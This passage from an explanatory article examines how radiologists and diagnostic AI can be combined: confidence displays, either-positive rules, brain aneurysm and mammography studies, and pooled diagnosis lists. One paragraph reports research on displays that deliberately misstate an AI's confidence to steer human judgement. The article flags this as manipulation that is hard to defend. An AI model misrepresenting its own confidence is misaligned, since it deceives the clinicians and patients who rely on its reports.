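But a blank display also carries information. Suppose 150 of 1,000 films show an opacity. The AI gives a prediction below 20% for 700 films, of which 35 have an opacity. The other 300 films, where the display is blank, contain the remaining 115 opacities. A radiologist who knows the rule can therefore infer from a blank display that the chance of an opacity is 38%, up from 15%. If the radiologist then treats this as independent of what they see on the film, they repeat the original mistake.

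A hospital might try to use radiologists' responses to exact probabilities to predict how well a new display would work. For instance, if 40% of the films with the message "uncertain" had an opacity, the hospital might assume that the message would have the same effect as a prediction of 40%. For an ideal reasoner, this assumption is correct when the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's among patients with the same disease status, but it can fail otherwise.

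Suppose the message covers 100 films with an AI prediction of 20% and 100 with a prediction of 60%. A radiologist finds 10 of the first group and 90 of the second suspicious, but only because she notices the same patch as the AI. Her suspicion therefore adds no information once she knows the exact prediction.

| What the AI shows | Correct probability if she is suspicious | Correct probability if she is not |
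|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40% | 40% | 40% |
| "Uncertain", covering 20% and 60% | 56% | 24% |

Both displays mean a 40% chance on average, but the right answer differs between them. Because radiologists' evidence overlaps with the AI's, a hospital would have to test the display it plans to use.

Gao and colleagues therefore make the display part of the choice. They cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people did better when they were told that the AI had passed them a case but were not shown its prediction. They also tested displays that change how confident the AI appears, using a simulation fitted to people's responses in two non-medical tasks. The best display raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.6% for judgements about art and from 72.2% to 73.3% for detecting sarcasm. In both tasks, the AI alone was slightly more accurate than people with the altered display. Deliberately misstating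 an AI's confidence would be hard to defend in a hospital, and Gao and colleagues warn that their method could be used to manipulate people.

### Combining separate readings by rule

A clinician and an AI can each judge a case without seeing the other's answer, and a fixed rule then combines their judgements. The simplest is the either-positive rule, under which the case is treated as positive if at least one of them reports disease.

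If two readers are independent among patients with the same disease status, the rule gives:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − first reader's sensitivity) × (1 − second reader's sensitivity)

specificity = first reader's specificity × second reader's specificity

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and each reader has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

| Rule | Patients found, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
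|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 40 | 48 | 80% | 95% |
| Act if either is positive | 48 | 93 | 96% | 90% |
| Act only if both are positive | 32 | 2 | 64% | 99.7% |

The either-positive rule finds eight more patients than one reader does, but raises about 45 more false alarms. It is worth using only if a miss is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The median radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment considered a miss twice as bad, and so would do better to rely on one reader.

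The second reader contributes less if both readers tend to miss the same patients. If the readers are independent, the second finds eight of the ten patients the first misses. If those ten are hard for everyone and the second finds only three, the two together find 43 patients instead of 48.

A more refined rule could use probabilities, as the statistical combination in the chest X-ray experiment did. But radiologists might change what they report once they know a formula will adjust it. If the formula takes a simple average, a radiologist who believes the chance is 70% and expects an AI estimate of 30% could report 100% to raise the result to 65%. Agarwal and colleagues leave such strategic responses to future research.

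Choosing between separate answers may be nearly as good as combining them. In another of Gao and colleagues' tests, a rule chose between a person's first estimate of a house price, either of two AI estimates, and a new estimate the person made after seeing the AI's. Its average error was 10.5%, compared with 13.4% for always using the better AI. When requesting a new estimate carried a high penalty, the rule used only the separate estimates, and its error was still 10.6%. The test group was made up of new people, but they may have judged some of the same 240 houses as the people in the training data, so the rule could have learned which source was best for a particular house.

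### Brain aneurysms

A 2026 study at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, shows what an either-positive rule could add in practice. An AI system from Aidoc checked 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened blood vessels. According to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026), the radiologists read the scans as part of their normal work and did not see the AI's results.

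The AI had a sensitivity of 84.6% and the radiologists 71.8%. When the radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the AI. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection*, adds that the AI found 55 aneurysms the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 30 that the AI missed. Together these figures imply the following counts:

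| Who flagged the scan | Aneurysm | No aneurysm |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 110 | 0 |
| Radiologist only | 30 | 11 |
| AI only | 55 | 46 |
| Neither | 0 | 3,604 |

Adding the AI's flags to the radiologists' would find 55 more aneurysms but add 46 false alarms, lowering specificity from 99.7% to 98.4%. That is less than one false alarm per extra aneurysm, a far better ratio than in the previous example, so the rule would be worthwhile even if a false alarm were as bad as a missed aneurysm. However, many of the extra aneurysms were small, and the study did not establish whether finding them helped patients.

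The zeros in the table are suspicious. The published sensitivities add up only if the study included only aneurysms that the radiologist or the AI had found, which makes the sensitivity of the either-positive rule 100% by construction. The two must also have shared no false alarms, perhaps because the researchers accepted any finding they agreed on as correct.

The counts allow a rough estimate of how many aneurysms both missed. If the radiologists and the AI missed aneurysms independently, the number missed by both would be about 30 × 55 / 110 = 15, giving a combined sensitivity of 93%. The true number is higher if small aneurysms are hard for both, which seems likely.

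The study also did not test radiologists working with the AI, although its lead author, Shlomit Stein, said the result suggests "radiologists using AI will outperform those who do not." In practice, a radiologist would probably review the 101 scans that only the AI flagged. A radiologist who accepted 80% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones would find 44 more aneurysms and raise nine more false alarms. How close real radiologists would come to this is unknown.

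The benefit also depended on where the patient was. Among inpatients, the AI found 18 additional aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only four additional aneurysms and raised more than four false alarms. O'Sullivan reports that the researchers suggest inpatients and emergency patients have more complex scans. If a larger study confirms the difference, a hospital could use the AI as a second reader for those patients but not for outpatients, assigning cases by care setting rather than by the AI's confidence.

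An earlier study of a different system found a similar division. According to AuntMinnie's *AANS*, radiologists or the Rapid Aneurysm software flagged 1,206 of 11,694 scans, and a review confirmed aneurysms in 524. The software found 460 of these and the radiologists found 372. If the review covered only flagged scans, the software alone found 152 and the radiologists alone found 64. But 57% of the flagged scans had no aneurysm, compared with 23% at Northwell, so following up every scan flagged by either would have created much more unnecessary work than at Northwell.

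### Breast screening

Some European breast screening programmes already combine independent readings from two radiologists for every mammogram. This improves detection but doubles the work, even though nearly all of the women are healthy. Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discusses two studies in which AI would do different parts of the job.

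In Norway, Moshina and colleagues tested an AI system on 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. It had an AUC of 0.93 for cancers found at screening or between screenings. Giving it each woman's earlier scans made no significant difference. The researchers estimated that if the AI read every examination first and only those it rated high-risk went on to a radiologist, radiologists would have about 70% fewer readings to do and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

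As in the delegation problem, the value of this exchange depends on the cost of a missed cancer. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, reads each mammogram twice and finds 600 cancers. The AI would save 140,000 readings and miss about 16 of those cancers, or one for roughly every 8,600 readings saved. At $10 per reading, the saving would be worth it only if a missed cancer cost less than about $86,000.

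The 2.7% figure is based only on cancers that screening had already found, so it includes those the AI would miss but not any that the AI would find and radiologists would not. The study was also retrospective, and radiologists who received only high-risk mammograms might read them differently than they read the usual mix.

The French study, by Tourasse and colleagues, used the AI as a safety net for mammograms that radiologists had classified as normal or benign. The AI can add suspicious cases but can't remove any, much like an either-positive rule. It can catch cancers that radiologists miss, and its misses do no harm as long as the radiologists don't become less careful. But radiologists still have to read every mammogram, and each false flag means an unnecessary second look. The Norwegian arrangement saves a great deal of work, but nobody checks the mammograms the AI has screened out.

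### Pooling lists of diagnoses

An either-positive rule, which counts a case as positive if either the clinician or the AI does, works for a yes-or-no question. When a patient could have any of hundreds of diseases, a rule has to combine lists of possible diagnoses instead, as Zöller and colleagues did with those from physicians and language models.

One simple way to pool two lists is to give each diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. Suppose a physician lists pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and heart failure, in that order, and a model lists pneumonia, pericarditis and pulmonary embolism:

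| Diagnosis | Physician's points | Model's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Pericarditis | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heart failure | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The pooled list puts pneumonia first and keeps pericarditis, which the physician had not considered. Neither party could have anchored on the other's answer.

The rule does not account for the reasons behind the rankings. If the physician ranked pulmonary embolism first because the patient had a swollen leg that nobody had written down, the model's ranking should count for less, but it would still get the same points. Zöller and colleagues' cases avoided this problem because the physician and the model read the same text. It would come up often with real patients, so the physician would need to be able to overrule the pooled answer.

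### What separation gives up

A clinician who can't see the AI's output may miss evidence that would have changed the diagnosis. In the brain CT study described earlier, the AI assigned a probability of only 46.3% to the mark that led six readers to correct a missed bleed, so a rule that hid uncertain predictions would have hidden that mark.

The case for hiding uncertain predictions comes from an experiment in which the AI did not mark anything on the film. Agarwal and colleagues say their conclusion may not hold for other kinds of AI assistance, such as generative AI.

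Sorting cases also changes how often clinicians should expect to find disease. In the earlier example with 1,000 films, radiologists who received only the 300 that the AI could not rule out would find an opacity in 38% of them instead of 15%. If they kept assuming 15%, they would miss more disease. If they overestimated the change, they would raise more false alarms, as in Littlefair and colleagues' experiment. Agarwal and colleagues' estimates do not include this effect because nobody had sorted the cases in their experiment. They refer readers to *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky, for the problem of changed expectations.

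The strongest argument against dividing cases permanently is that radiologists may learn to use AI better. Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing cases only as long as radiologists keep making the same mistakes. A radiologist who learned to allow for the evidence they share with the AI would get closer to the ideal reasoner's results, and most of the costly cases should then go to a radiologist with AI. But radiologists who never see the AI's uncertain predictions will not learn to use them.

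A delegation rule can also become outdated. The AI may improve, or its predictions may become less reliable when the hospital buys a new scanner, but once the AI decides all the easy cases alone, the hospital has no radiologists' readings of those cases to compare with its answers. The hospital could have radiologists read a small random sample of those films, some with the AI's prediction and some without it.
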